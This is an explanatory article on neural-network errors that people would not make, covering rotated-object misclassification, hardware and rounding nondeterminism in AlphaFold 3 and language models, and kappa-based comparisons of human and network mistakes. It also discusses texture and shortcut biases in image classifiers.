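# Machine-specific errors in neural networks and why they differ from human mistakes

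## What is a machine-specific error?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers set by training on examples, and only a little on rules written by a programmer. Networks now label photographs, write text and predict the shapes of molecules, and some of their mistakes look very strange to the people who use them. A machine-specific error is a mistake that results from how a network was built, trained or run, and that a person would not typically make. "Specific" can mean typical of machines as opposed to people, or particular to one machine, which may be one trained network, one type of chip or one faulty device.

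*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) describes an error typical of machines, in which an image network took a cannon, viewed at a 90-degree angle, for a harp. Misidentifying a jeep photographed from underneath is less distinctive of machines, because the jeep could be any sort of car from that angle and a person might well miss it too. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, asked people and networks to choose between two names for computer-drawn objects. When the objects were upright, four of the five pure image networks made no mistakes. When the objects were rotated, the best of the five got 70.1% right, where guessing would give 50%, and people with unlimited time got 98.9%. The test was a little unfair to networks, since the researchers had picked about half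 of the rotated views because another network had misidentified the objects in them. On the other rotated views, the best network still got only 82% right, while people got nearly 100%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which handles both pictures and text, scored 97.7% on the rotated objects, so the weakness is common among networks but not universal.

The other kind of case involves no people. AlphaFold 3, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts how proteins and smaller molecules fit together. For each input it generates five candidate structures and ranks them by a confidence score. In *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, Pazienza (2026) ran it on two generations of Google's TPU chips with the same trained network, inputs and seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). The top-ranked candidate differed in 54 of 300 predictions. Preparing the program afresh on either chip never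 changed the result, so the difference came with the change of chip.

Errors like the harp are specific to machines as a class, and several networks often share them. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) reports a computer search for poses that misled one image classifier. Of the poses found, 99.4% also misled a second classifier with a different design. The AlphaFold discrepancy, by contrast, depends on which chip runs the computation.

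Some researchers call the errors typical of machines "non-human errors". In Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, a network sorted 18,500 photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds. It mistook a cat for a dog or a dog for a cat in 1,843 of them, nearly 10%. These errors count as non-human because they confuse two species, though nobody tested whether people make them. Confusing a Siberian husky with a malamute would count as human-like. For skin lesions, the paper counts confusing malignant with benign as a non-human error but concedes that people make some of these errors too, so the label there means something closer to "dangerous".

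### How a network reaches an answer

A network turns its input into a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and passes the results on, layer after layer. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training sets and that stay fixed when the network is in use. They begin close to random. During training the network gets an example, say a photograph of a husky, and assigns a probability to every possible label. A formula called the loss then measures how far off it was. The usual choice is

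loss = −log(probability given to the correct label).

The training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times with more examples.

The formula uses only the probability that the network gives the correct label. If that label is "husky" and its probability is 0.2, the loss is about 1.6 (using natural logarithms), whether the remaining 0.8 went to "malamute" or to "Persian cat". Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates point out that this way of training penalises a sensible mistake and an absurd one equally. A network can reach high accuracy and still make some errors that no person would.

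Inference means running the trained network on an input to get an output. The last layer produces a logit, a raw score, for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score unless it is sampling. For an image classifier, the possible answers are labels. For a language model, they are tokens, the units of text (often parts of words) that the model reads and writes. The model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs again on the result. Always picking the highest-scoring token is called greedy decoding, and it involves no deliberate randomness. But each token becomes part of the input for all the later ones, so changing a single token can change the rest of the reply.

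In principle, then, greedy decoding should give the same text every time. In practice, computers store numbers in limited space and have to round them. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that the common 16-bit formats round 1.00012 to 1.0. This floating-point rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. The resulting differences change the output only when the two most likely next words are close in probability. In an example from the paper, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In a run with different settings, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two replies differed from that word on.

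### Where errors come from

Errors can come from training, the encoding of the input, the arithmetic of a run, or a fault in a chip or software. A useful test for telling these sources apart is to load an exact copy of the weights on another computer and see whether the error comes back.

A network's weights store what it learned in training, and copying the network copies them. If the network labels a cannon as a harp, a copy on another computer will do the same, unless the top two scores were so close that rounding could swap them. A second network trained from scratch is not a copy, and it may make errors on different inputs.

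Before the network runs, software encodes the user's words. It wraps them in a template, which marks whose turn it is and may add other text, and then cuts the result into tokens. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) describes a download site that supplied bit-for-bit copies of the weights of the language model Llama 3.1, but with a wrong and much shorter template. The problem affects every copy that runs with that template and goes away when the same weights run with the right one.

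Encoding problems can also be mistaken for other problems. While comparing graphics chips (GPUs) in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) noticed that the template for a related model, Llama 3.2, inserts the current date. Tests that ran past midnight therefore gave the model different text. This alone produced up to 37.6 percentage points of apparent disagreement between chips in runs that would otherwise have had none.

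With the date fixed, many outputs still differed because of differences in the arithmetic of the run. Cooper and colleagues ran three language models with greedy decoding on three types of NVIDIA chip. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems got different text on at least two of the chips. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that switching between two 16-bit number formats on the same hardware changed the output for 49% to 100% of prompts.

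An error of this kind will usually recur on another copy if the chip, software and workload are identical. If any of these changes, the error may disappear or a new one may appear. Recompiling the same program, which means translating it again into instructions for the chip, can be enough of a change. When Pazienza did this on an NVIDIA L4 chip, the top-ranked structure changed in 7.3% of predictions.

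In all of those cases the equipment worked as its makers intended, but errors can also occur when it doesn't. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a misconfiguration on the company's TPU servers in August 2025 that gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who wrote to its Claude models in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply. In the same weeks, a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions, affected the step that finds the most probable tokens. This step sometimes returned completely wrong results on TPUs, while the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

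Errors from a fault recur wherever the fault is present, and only there. A bad setting affects every server that has it. A defective chip may give wrong answers while the chip next to it, running the same weights, gives the right ones. The stray Thai greeting was machine-specific in both senses, because a person writing English would be unlikely to produce it and only some of the servers did.

Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, where the physical machine fails, from errors of conclusion, where the design of the program is at fault. In *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) ask how far this distinction applies to systems that learn from data. A defective chip clearly produces errors of functioning, but rounding errors don't fit either category well, because the chip works as designed and the program is mathematically sound.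 Errors from training raise a deeper problem. Buda and colleagues argue that a learned model lacks a proper specification because its function emerged from the training data instead of being set beforehand by a designer. Some other standard is therefore needed for calling an output wrong.

### What counts as wrong

For image networks, the standard has mostly been a human label. The best-known test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the images that researchers use for testing. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, 33.3% of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One snake was labelled "Saharan horned viper", so a network that answered "sidewinder", a lookalike species, was marked wrong. The team traced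 the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder".

Claims about strange machine errors depend on whether the network was actually wrong. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) cites an expert review of 676 supposed mistakes by two leading networks. In 298 of them (44%), the network's answer was correct or ambiguous, or the label was faulty. Some disputes have no factual answer. For example, Volkov and colleagues had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun, and they settled the question by writing down a convention.

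Physical measurement seems to provide a more reliable test of correctness. For AlphaFold 3, Pazienza counted a prediction as correct if the small molecule lay within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its position in experiments and passed a set of validity checks. Between the two TPU generations, the top-ranked structure changed in 18.0% of predictions, but it switched between correct and incorrect in only 3.7%. When the structures differed, the two positions were typically 0.18 ångströms apart, a fraction of the width of an atom. Even the switches were mostly borderline. In 39 of the 41 switches across six comparisons of chips and settings, the only check whose result changed was the minimum distance between the small molecule and the protein, and both positions stayed within the 2-ångström limit.

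A user's intention is a third possible standard, and it can conflict with the facts. Buda and colleagues imagine a system intended to classify faces by gendered traits. It labels a man with feminine features as female, which is correct by its intended function but factually wrong.

The scoring program can also produce errors by itself. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) took one language model's replies to 1,319 mathematics problems and scored the same saved replies with three different rules for finding the final answer. The score was 90.37% under one rule and 54.59% under another. In a separate run, limiting each reply to eight tokens reduced the same model's accuracy to 0.08%, because the replies stopped before they reached an answer.

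When two machines give different outputs, the difference proves that at least one is wrong only if the outputs can't both be right. If two chips name different capitals for France, at least one has made an error, but two chips can also word the same correct solution differently. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) compared one small language model on two graphics chips and found different tokens in 58.2% of calls in one set of tests, yet accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) likewise found average gaps of under a point between hardware platforms.

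A model can have the same average accuracy on two chips and still get different problems wrong on each. Its average accuracy can also differ. Yuan and colleagues ran one reasoning model on a competition mathematics test under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and workload, and the standard deviation of its accuracy was about 9 percentage points. The test has only 30 problems, so each answer changes the score by more than 3 points.

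### The human side of the comparison

The phrase "a person would not typically make it" assumes that people's mistakes have something in common, and to a fair extent they do. People have similar senses and develop in similar ways. As children they turn objects over and walk around them, while an image classifier typically learns from still photographs. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) tested people and networks on distorted images and found that people's errors matched other people's more closely than they matched those of almost any network.

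People also know the ordinary causes of their own mistakes, such as fatigue and distraction. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) count these among the things that make human error predictable. A network doesn't get tired. People also make different mistakes from networks when they are rushed. When Ollikka and colleagues showed people the rotated objects for a fraction of a second, their accuracy fell towards the networks' level, but they tended to go wrong on different images.

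Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) caution that human error is not uniform. A layperson may often misjudge a mole in a way that would be bizarre for a dermatologist. Calling an error typical of machines therefore requires saying which people the machine is being compared with and how long they had to look.

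## Do networks and people fail on the same items?

A person and a network can each label 90% of a set of photographs correctly and still mislabel different ones. For example, the person might miss blurry photographs, while the network might miss objects against odd backgrounds. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two observers work the same way.

Comparing networks and people image by image gives better evidence of whether they use the same method. Two observers who use the same method should find the same images hard, so if their errors fall on different images, their methods probably differ. But errors on the same images don't prove that the methods are the same. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that work differently but always produce the same list.

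### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two accurate observers agree on most images even when their mistakes are unrelated, so the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong is a poor measure of whether they fail on the same ones. Two people who are each 95% right must agree on at least 90% of the images, even if they never miss the same one. Geirhos and colleagues therefore compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, and call the result error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 that psychologists and doctors use to measure how well two raters agree.

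Call the two accuracies p1 and p2. If the observers' errors are unrelated, both are right on a fraction p1p2 of the images and both are wrong on a fraction (1 − p1)(1 − p2). Adding these gives

expected agreement = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

Agreement can't go above 1, so the most by which it can beat chance is 1 − expected. Kappa is the fraction of that room that the two observers fill:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

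A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means the observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images. A negative value means they tend to fail on different images.

Take two observers, A and B, who each get 900 of 1,000 images right and who have 40 errors in common:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 840 | 60 |
| A wrong | 60 | 40 |

A and B are both right on 840 of the 1,000 images and both wrong on 40, so their observed agreement is 0.88. If their errors were independent, B would miss a tenth of the 100 images that A missed, and they would share only 10 errors. Their expected agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33.

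Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when A and B are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of answers B would copy from A if it answered the rest independently. In the example, that share is a third. Copying a third of A's answers reproduces about 33 of A's 100 errors, and B's 10% error rate on the other 67 images A got wrong adds about 7 more, for a total of 40 shared errors.

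### What kappa leaves out

Kappa depends only on whether each answer is right, so if A mistakes a blurred bear for a dog and B mistakes it for a chair, that counts as agreement. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* uses a second measure, misclassification agreement, which is based on how often two observers give the same wrong label to images they both get wrong. The formula is the same as before, except that the chance term now depends on how often each observer uses each label. Suppose A and B gave the same wrong label on 22 of their 40 shared errors, or 55%, and would do so 10% of the time by chance. Their misclassification agreement is then (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.5.

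A difference in accuracy also limits kappa. If A gets 90% right and B gets 60%, they must disagree on at least 30% of the images. They would agree on 58% by chance, so kappa can't exceed about 0.29, even if B misses every image that A misses. If one observer makes no errors, kappa is 0 regardless of how the other does. A low kappa can therefore mean that two observers fail on different images, or only that one fails much more often.

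Small experiments give noisy estimates of kappa. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers and found that even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, so that there are enough errors to compare. Many studies of people and networks have used far fewer images and reported no confidence intervals.

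### The first comparisons

Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 study used human data from an earlier experiment, in which ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The pictures included 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. An answer to a cue-conflict image counted as correct if it matched the shape.

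Sixteen standard convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image, classified the same pictures. All had been trained on ImageNet. The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network with a brain-inspired design. Its makers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate visual system that recognises objects.

On the cue-conflict images, kappa averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. The brain-inspired CORnet-S did no better, at 0.066, and AlexNet, from 2012, scored slightly higher than either, at 0.080. Networks agreed with each other far more than people did, with a kappa of 0.711 between CORnet-S and ResNet-50. The highest value for any pair, 0.793 on the line drawings, came from two networks of different design, one with 18 layers and the other with 121.

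Part of the large apparent gap between people and networks comes from their different accuracies, which limit how high kappa can be. On the cue-conflict images, the ten people averaged about 78% and ResNet-50 got 18%, largely because networks of this kind tend to classify images by texture. Kappa therefore can't exceed about 0.12, and the measured 0.068 is more than half of that maximum. On the line drawings, people averaged 87% and ResNet-50 got 14%, so kappa had to be below 0.05 whichever drawings the network got wrong.

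The silhouettes were a fairer test because people averaged 75% on them and ResNet-50 got 54%, which allows a kappa of up to about 0.55. On these pictures, networks that did better on ImageNet made more human-like errors. The relation was reversed on ordinary photographs, but only two people took that part of the experiment.

The agreement between networks is harder to dismiss. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 both got 18% of the cue-conflict images right, so kappa could have taken any value up to 1. Their kappa of 0.711 implies that when one network got an image right, the other did too about three-quarters of the time. Engineers often combine the votes of several networks in the hope that one will correct another's mistakes, but Geirhos and colleagues noted that this works poorly when the networks make the same mistakes.

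### Larger networks and more data

A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. In a darkened laboratory, 90 people made 85,120 judgements on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, rotated photographs and photographs with added noise or reduced contrast. The researchers tested 52 networks on the same pictures. Some networks had trained on a million images and others on nearly a billion.

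The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 sets, but they still tended to make errors on different images than people did. Klein and colleagues estimated that human-human and human-network kappa differed by roughly 0.2 in this study.

That overall difference mixes two patterns. On 12 of the sets, the networks were more accurate than people, the gap in kappa was large, and the better networks did not make more human-like errors. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), people were more accurate, and a network's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. Part of this relation must again be arithmetic, since the limit on a weak network's kappa rises as its accuracy improves towards the human level.

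But accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate than people overall but still had poor error consistency with them. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, had much higher error consistency with people. On the sketches, a few of the networks with the most training data, including CLIP, matched people's errors better than they matched those of standard networks, which no earlier network had done.

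Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out what set CLIP apart. They used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a new ResNet-50 on those labels, but it did no better on altered pictures. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method did very badly on the altered pictures. They concluded that neither the network's design nor its training method was enough without the other.

Most of the other networks tended to fail on the same items, including transformers and networks trained without labels. The researchers suspected that shared training data was the cause. Data often contain shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training images but not in general, and two networks trained on the same photographs may learn the same shortcuts. If so, two networks of the same design trained on very different datasets should agree less than two networks of different designs trained on the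 same dataset. The team's tests supported this prediction.

Klein and colleagues later recalculated every kappa from the 2021 data on 10,000 random resamples to see how stable the results were. The main finding held: people still agreed with each other more than networks agreed with people. The ranking of the networks was much less secure, because each network's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The same weakness affects Brain-Score, a well-known ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, which uses these data for part of its score. A version of CLIP came first on error consistency, but any of the top ten could have been second.

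### Distortions matched for difficulty

Averages over many distortions have another drawback. A slight blur and a heavy blur pose very different problems, and there is no obvious way to say how much blur is as bad as a given amount of noise. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, published in March 2026, uses people as the measuring stick. The study covers 14 of the 17 picture sets from 2021. For each distortion at each strength, the researchers took people's accuracy a and converted it to log-odds, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. They then calculated

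difficulty score = (mean log-odds with distortion − mean log-odds without) / standard deviation without.

The more negative the score, the harder the distortion is for people. The researchers used statistical clustering to sort the conditions into four groups: roughly as easy as undistorted pictures, mildly distorted, severely distorted and extreme. In the extreme group, people did no better than guessing among the 16 categories. The researchers left this group out of the comparison with networks because errors aren't meaningful when nobody can recognise the pictures.

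Under mild distortion, people tended to miss the same pictures and often gave the same wrong label, apparently because the distorted picture looked like something else. Under severe distortion they agreed less, and agreement on the wrong label fell faster than agreement on which pictures were hard. With very low contrast, people agreed strongly on which pictures they could recognise but gave different answers when they were wrong.

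The study compared 31 networks from three families: convolutional networks; vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate each patch to all the others; and vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from pictures and text together. The researchers averaged each network's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average among people. A score of 1 would mean that the network resembled people as closely as people resemble each other.

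On mild distortions, vision-language models and convolutional networks both made more human-like errors than vision transformers. On severe distortions, vision-language models and transformers made about equally human-like errors, and convolutional networks made the least human-like ones. The paper's introduction swaps convolutional networks and transformers, but its statistical tests and abstract both match the order given here. The result for mild distortions is another example of accuracy not predicting similarity to people, since the transformers were usually more accurate than the convolutional networks on undistorted pictures but made less human-like errors on mildly distorted ones.

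For convolutional networks, kappa with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and heavy noise. Low accuracy may explain some of that, because the difficulty scale makes conditions equally hard for people but not for networks. But misclassification agreement was also very low, and low accuracy doesn't limit it in the same way because it includes only pictures that both the networks and people got wrong. The convolutional networks seem to have made more mistakes than people, and different ones.

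No network agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other. Several came close on misclassification agreement when the distortion was mild, so some distorted pictures mislead people and networks in the same way. The human level of agreement is an estimate based on only four people per condition.

### Questions about pictures

These experiments all involve naming a single object, and most of the networks tested are now old. In *HumanVQA* (November 2026), Kang, Wang and colleagues reported a similar comparison for models that answer questions about pictures. They took 960 pairs of pictures and questions from ten existing tests and reduced each to a choice between two answers. They collected 35,136 answers from 153 people and tested 20 models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

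People answered under four viewing conditions. They saw the picture either for 80 milliseconds, which is too short to move the eyes, or for as long as they liked. They saw the question either only after the picture or both before and after it. The last column below gives the average kappa between one person's answers and the majority answers of the others in the same condition.

| Condition | Picture visible for | Question first appears | Accuracy | Kappa between one person and the rest |
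|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | After the picture | 66.9% | 0.37 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Before the picture | 68.7% | 0.39 |
| Free viewing | Unlimited | After the picture | 75.8% | 0.51 |
| Guided search | Unlimited | Before the picture | 81.0% | 0.63 |

Whether many of the models count as better than people depends on the condition people were tested in. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat people in the guided search. Most published reports that introduce such tests don't make clear which comparison was made. Of the 101 that Kang and colleagues checked, 52 gave no human score, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit.

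The highest kappa between any model and the majority of people, in any condition, was about 0.4. This is well above the values that standard networks reached in 2020, though the tasks are too different to compare directly, and well below the 0.63 between one person and the rest in the guided search. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, more than people did in any condition, but it often missed different questions than people did.

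Each model got between 32 and 71 items right that most people in the guided search got wrong. For the eleven strongest models that read the picture and question together, 76% of these items came from three tests that supply 30% of the whole set. One of these tests, V*, asks about small details in large photographs. People in the guided search scored 60.6% on the V* items, where guessing would give 50%, while V*'s makers report a human score of 98.95%. The two scores cover different selections of items and different answer formats, but the 38-point gap still suggests that people in the guided search couldn't see the details they needed.

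Errors on items that people find easy were more scattered across models. In the guided search, at least 85% of people answered each of 518 items correctly. All eleven strong models solved 261 of these, and at least one model missed each of the other 257. Only two items were missed by nine or more models. If one strong model gets an easy question wrong, a user can therefore expect most of the others to get it right.

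### Are the comparisons fair?

People and networks work under different limits, and some differences in their errors may come from those limits alone. The psychologist Firestone made this argument in 2020 in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, using a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does in a particular test. Babies drop their toys without any sign of knowing that the toys will fall. But they stare longer at an object that appears to float in mid-air in a puppet show than at one resting on a surface. They know something about gravity, but their poor hand control hides it when they handle toys.

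Firestone recommends three ways to make a comparison fairer: giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each side. In an example of the second, he and a colleague showed people patterns of visual noise that image networks confidently label as familiar objects. One swirling pattern of grey bars gets the label "crossword puzzle". A person free to describe it would never call it that, but a network has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict.

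The third remedy overturned a claim that people rely on distinct features to recognise objects and networks don't. The claim came from researchers who cropped photographs into smaller and smaller patches and found that people's accuracy dropped suddenly at a certain size, while a network's declined gradually. They had chosen the patches to suit human vision. When another team chose patches to suit the network, its accuracy dropped suddenly too. The network still needed different patches from people, so a difference remained, but it was smaller than first claimed.

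Fair testing can also confirm a difference. In one experiment, nine convolutional networks learned to judge whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other. The same networks stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. The gap can't be due to human limits such as blurry vision, because people did better, or to different answer options, because people and networks chose between the same two.

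The 2020 and 2021 studies of altered pictures had already placed some limits on people to make their task more like a network's. Participants saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds and had to choose among 16 categories. A gap between people and networks remained, as it did when Ollikka and colleagues gave people little time to identify rotated objects.

Kang and colleagues varied the limits, so their results test the argument more directly. Six of their models are dual encoders, which convert the picture and the text into numbers separately and choose the answer whose numbers best fit the picture's. A dual encoder processes the picture without the question, much like a person who gets the question only after seeing the picture. If this limit shapes its errors, they should resemble those of people who saw the picture only briefly.

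They do, up to a point. Five of the six dual encoders made errors most like those of people in the glimpse condition, and the sixth made errors most like those of people in the cued glimpse condition. However, an inaccurate model's errors may resemble those of people who had only a glimpse simply because both miss the harder items. To check this, the researchers shuffled each model's correct answers among items that people found about equally difficult. This kept the model's accuracy and its general trouble with hard items, but removed any finer match with people. Five of the six dual encoders matched people in the glimpse condition no better than their shuffled versions did. The match was also weak in absolute terms. For SigLIP, a typical dual encoder, kappa with people in the glimpse condition was about 0.13, compared with 0.37 between one of those people and the rest.

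The other 14 models process the picture and the question together. Eight made errors most like those of people in the guided search, and three made errors most like those of people in free viewing. The three least accurate models were closest to people who had only a glimpse. Nine of the 14 resembled guided search more than shuffling could explain. With more time, then, people made errors more like those of these models. The matches for individual models are uncertain, and another reasonable way of calculating agreement leaves only four of the 14 closest to guided search. The difference between the two types of model is more certain, though it shrinks when accuracy is taken into account.

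When the researchers reduced the visual detail available to one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 1,280 image tokens to 16, its accuracy fell from 88% to 76%. Its errors became most like those of people in free viewing, rather than those of people who had only a glimpse. The researchers also told 12 models to answer as a person would after an 80-millisecond look. This changed many of the answers but did not make the models' errors more like human ones. Accuracy varied by no more than 3 points between the simulated conditions, compared with 14 points for real people.

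Firestone is right that test conditions matter, since they changed people's accuracy by 14 points and changed which people a model most resembled. But no model's kappa with people rose above about 0.4 in any of the four conditions, so differences in viewing time and in when people saw the question don't explain the gap in the guided search.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from how people viewed the pictures. Participants saw every picture on an ordinary screen, at most 6.7 inches wide, and couldn't zoom in. All eleven strong models solved 18 items that at least half of the people in the guided search got wrong, and nine of these came from V*, the test of small details. Kang and colleagues propose adding a condition in which people can zoom, which would show how many of these errors disappear once people can see the relevant details.

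## What do image networks rely on that people do not?

Giving people more viewing time or letting them zoom in might remove some of the differences between their errors and those of networks. Other differences arise because networks identify objects by features that people hardly use. A person recognises a cow mainly by its shape. Training only lowers a network's loss, so the network can learn any feature that helps predict the label. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, the network can use the grass to identify them. The grass is a shortcut if it is a less reliable clue in the images the network is later used on, because cows in those images often stand somewhere else.

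### How a shortcut wins

Suppose a network is trained to distinguish cows from camels. In 95% of the training photographs, the background matches the animal, with cows on grass and camels on sand. After training, the network is used on photographs where the background matches only 50% of the time.

A network that uses nothing but the background does best in training by giving the matching animal a probability of 0.95. Its average loss is then

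0.95 × −log(0.95) + 0.05 × −log(0.05) ≈ 0.20.

A network that always gave each animal a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, so using the background alone removes about 70% of the loss. The usual test doesn't reveal the problem, because test photographs normally come from the same source as the training photographs, so the network gets 95% of them right. In use, its accuracy falls to 50%. Its loss rises to 1.52, which is worse than guessing, because it still gives the wrong animal a probability of 0.95 whenever the background doesn't match the animal.

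Learning shape as well doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the network can also extract the animal's shape, which gives the right answer for 90% of images in training and in use, and that the two cues fail independently. Using both lowers the training loss to about 0.12, so training favors learning shape. But in training, the background is right and the shape wrong in 9.5% of images (0.95 × 0.10), while the reverse happens in only 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). The network with the lowest possible training loss therefore follows the background whenever the two cues conflict. In use it still gets only 50% right, while a network that used only shape would get 90%.

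If shape predicted the label correctly more than 95% of the time, the best network would classify by shape instead. But training may not find that network. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which features that were easy to extract suppressed harder ones that predicted the label better.

### Texture against shape

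The best-known candidate for a shortcut in image networks is texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) pointed to evidence that classifying ImageNet photographs doesn't require recognizing whole shapes, although many researchers had assumed that networks combine edges into parts and parts into shapes. A BagNet can use only small patches of an image and can't relate distant patches to each other. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which might show fur but never a whole animal, a BagNet ranked the correct label among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for a standard ResNet-50.

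To find out which cue decides the answer, the team made the cue-conflict images that later served to measure error consistency. They started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, such as elephant skin, and used only pictures that all four networks in the study labelled correctly. A style-transfer program then redrew objects with the textures of other categories. People and networks sorted the results into 16 categories. The instructions told people that there was no right or wrong answer. The score, called shape bias, leaves out answers that match neither cue:

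shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Image networks often rely on texture where people rely on shape. When images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either one. ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%, and three other networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. For a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top label was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%.

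To test whether the training photographs caused the preference for texture, the researchers repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This kept most of the shape but stopped texture from predicting the label. The 9-pixel BagNet, trained and tested on these pictures, had the correct label in its top five only 10.0% of the time. A ResNet-50 with the same design as before reached a shape bias of 81% when trained on them, so the preference for texture had come largely from the data.

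The network trained only on repainted pictures had an accuracy of 60.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1% for the original network. Training on both sets and finishing with ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%, slightly above the original. The network trained only on repainted pictures was also more accurate than the original on almost every distortion the team tried, except blur.

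### Was it really texture?

Later studies found several problems with this test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the style-transfer program copied colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. The program also spread the texture over the background, so the texture covered more of the picture than the shape did. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the 16 objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

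A network that prefers one cue when cues conflict may not depend on that cue in ordinary pictures. To measure dependence, Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs and recorded how much accuracy remained. They shuffled pictures cut into 9 squares, which breaks up the overall shape, or 36 squares, which also breaks up parts such as wheels and faces. In other versions, they smoothed away fine texture or removed colour. Twenty people took the same test. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

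| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when shuffling destroyed small parts than when smoothing removed texture. The researchers conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. That correction seems right, but the network still lost about 20% of its accuracy without fine texture, while people lost only 2%. The measurements are imperfect because smoothing leaves some texture and shuffling adds artificial edges between the squares.

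A modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after the finer shuffle, and CLIP came very close to people on every measure. ResNet-50 depended more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on satellite images. Fields and housing estates are largely patterns, so texture may be a sound basis for the answer there, since a cue is a shortcut only if it stops predicting the answer once the network is in use.

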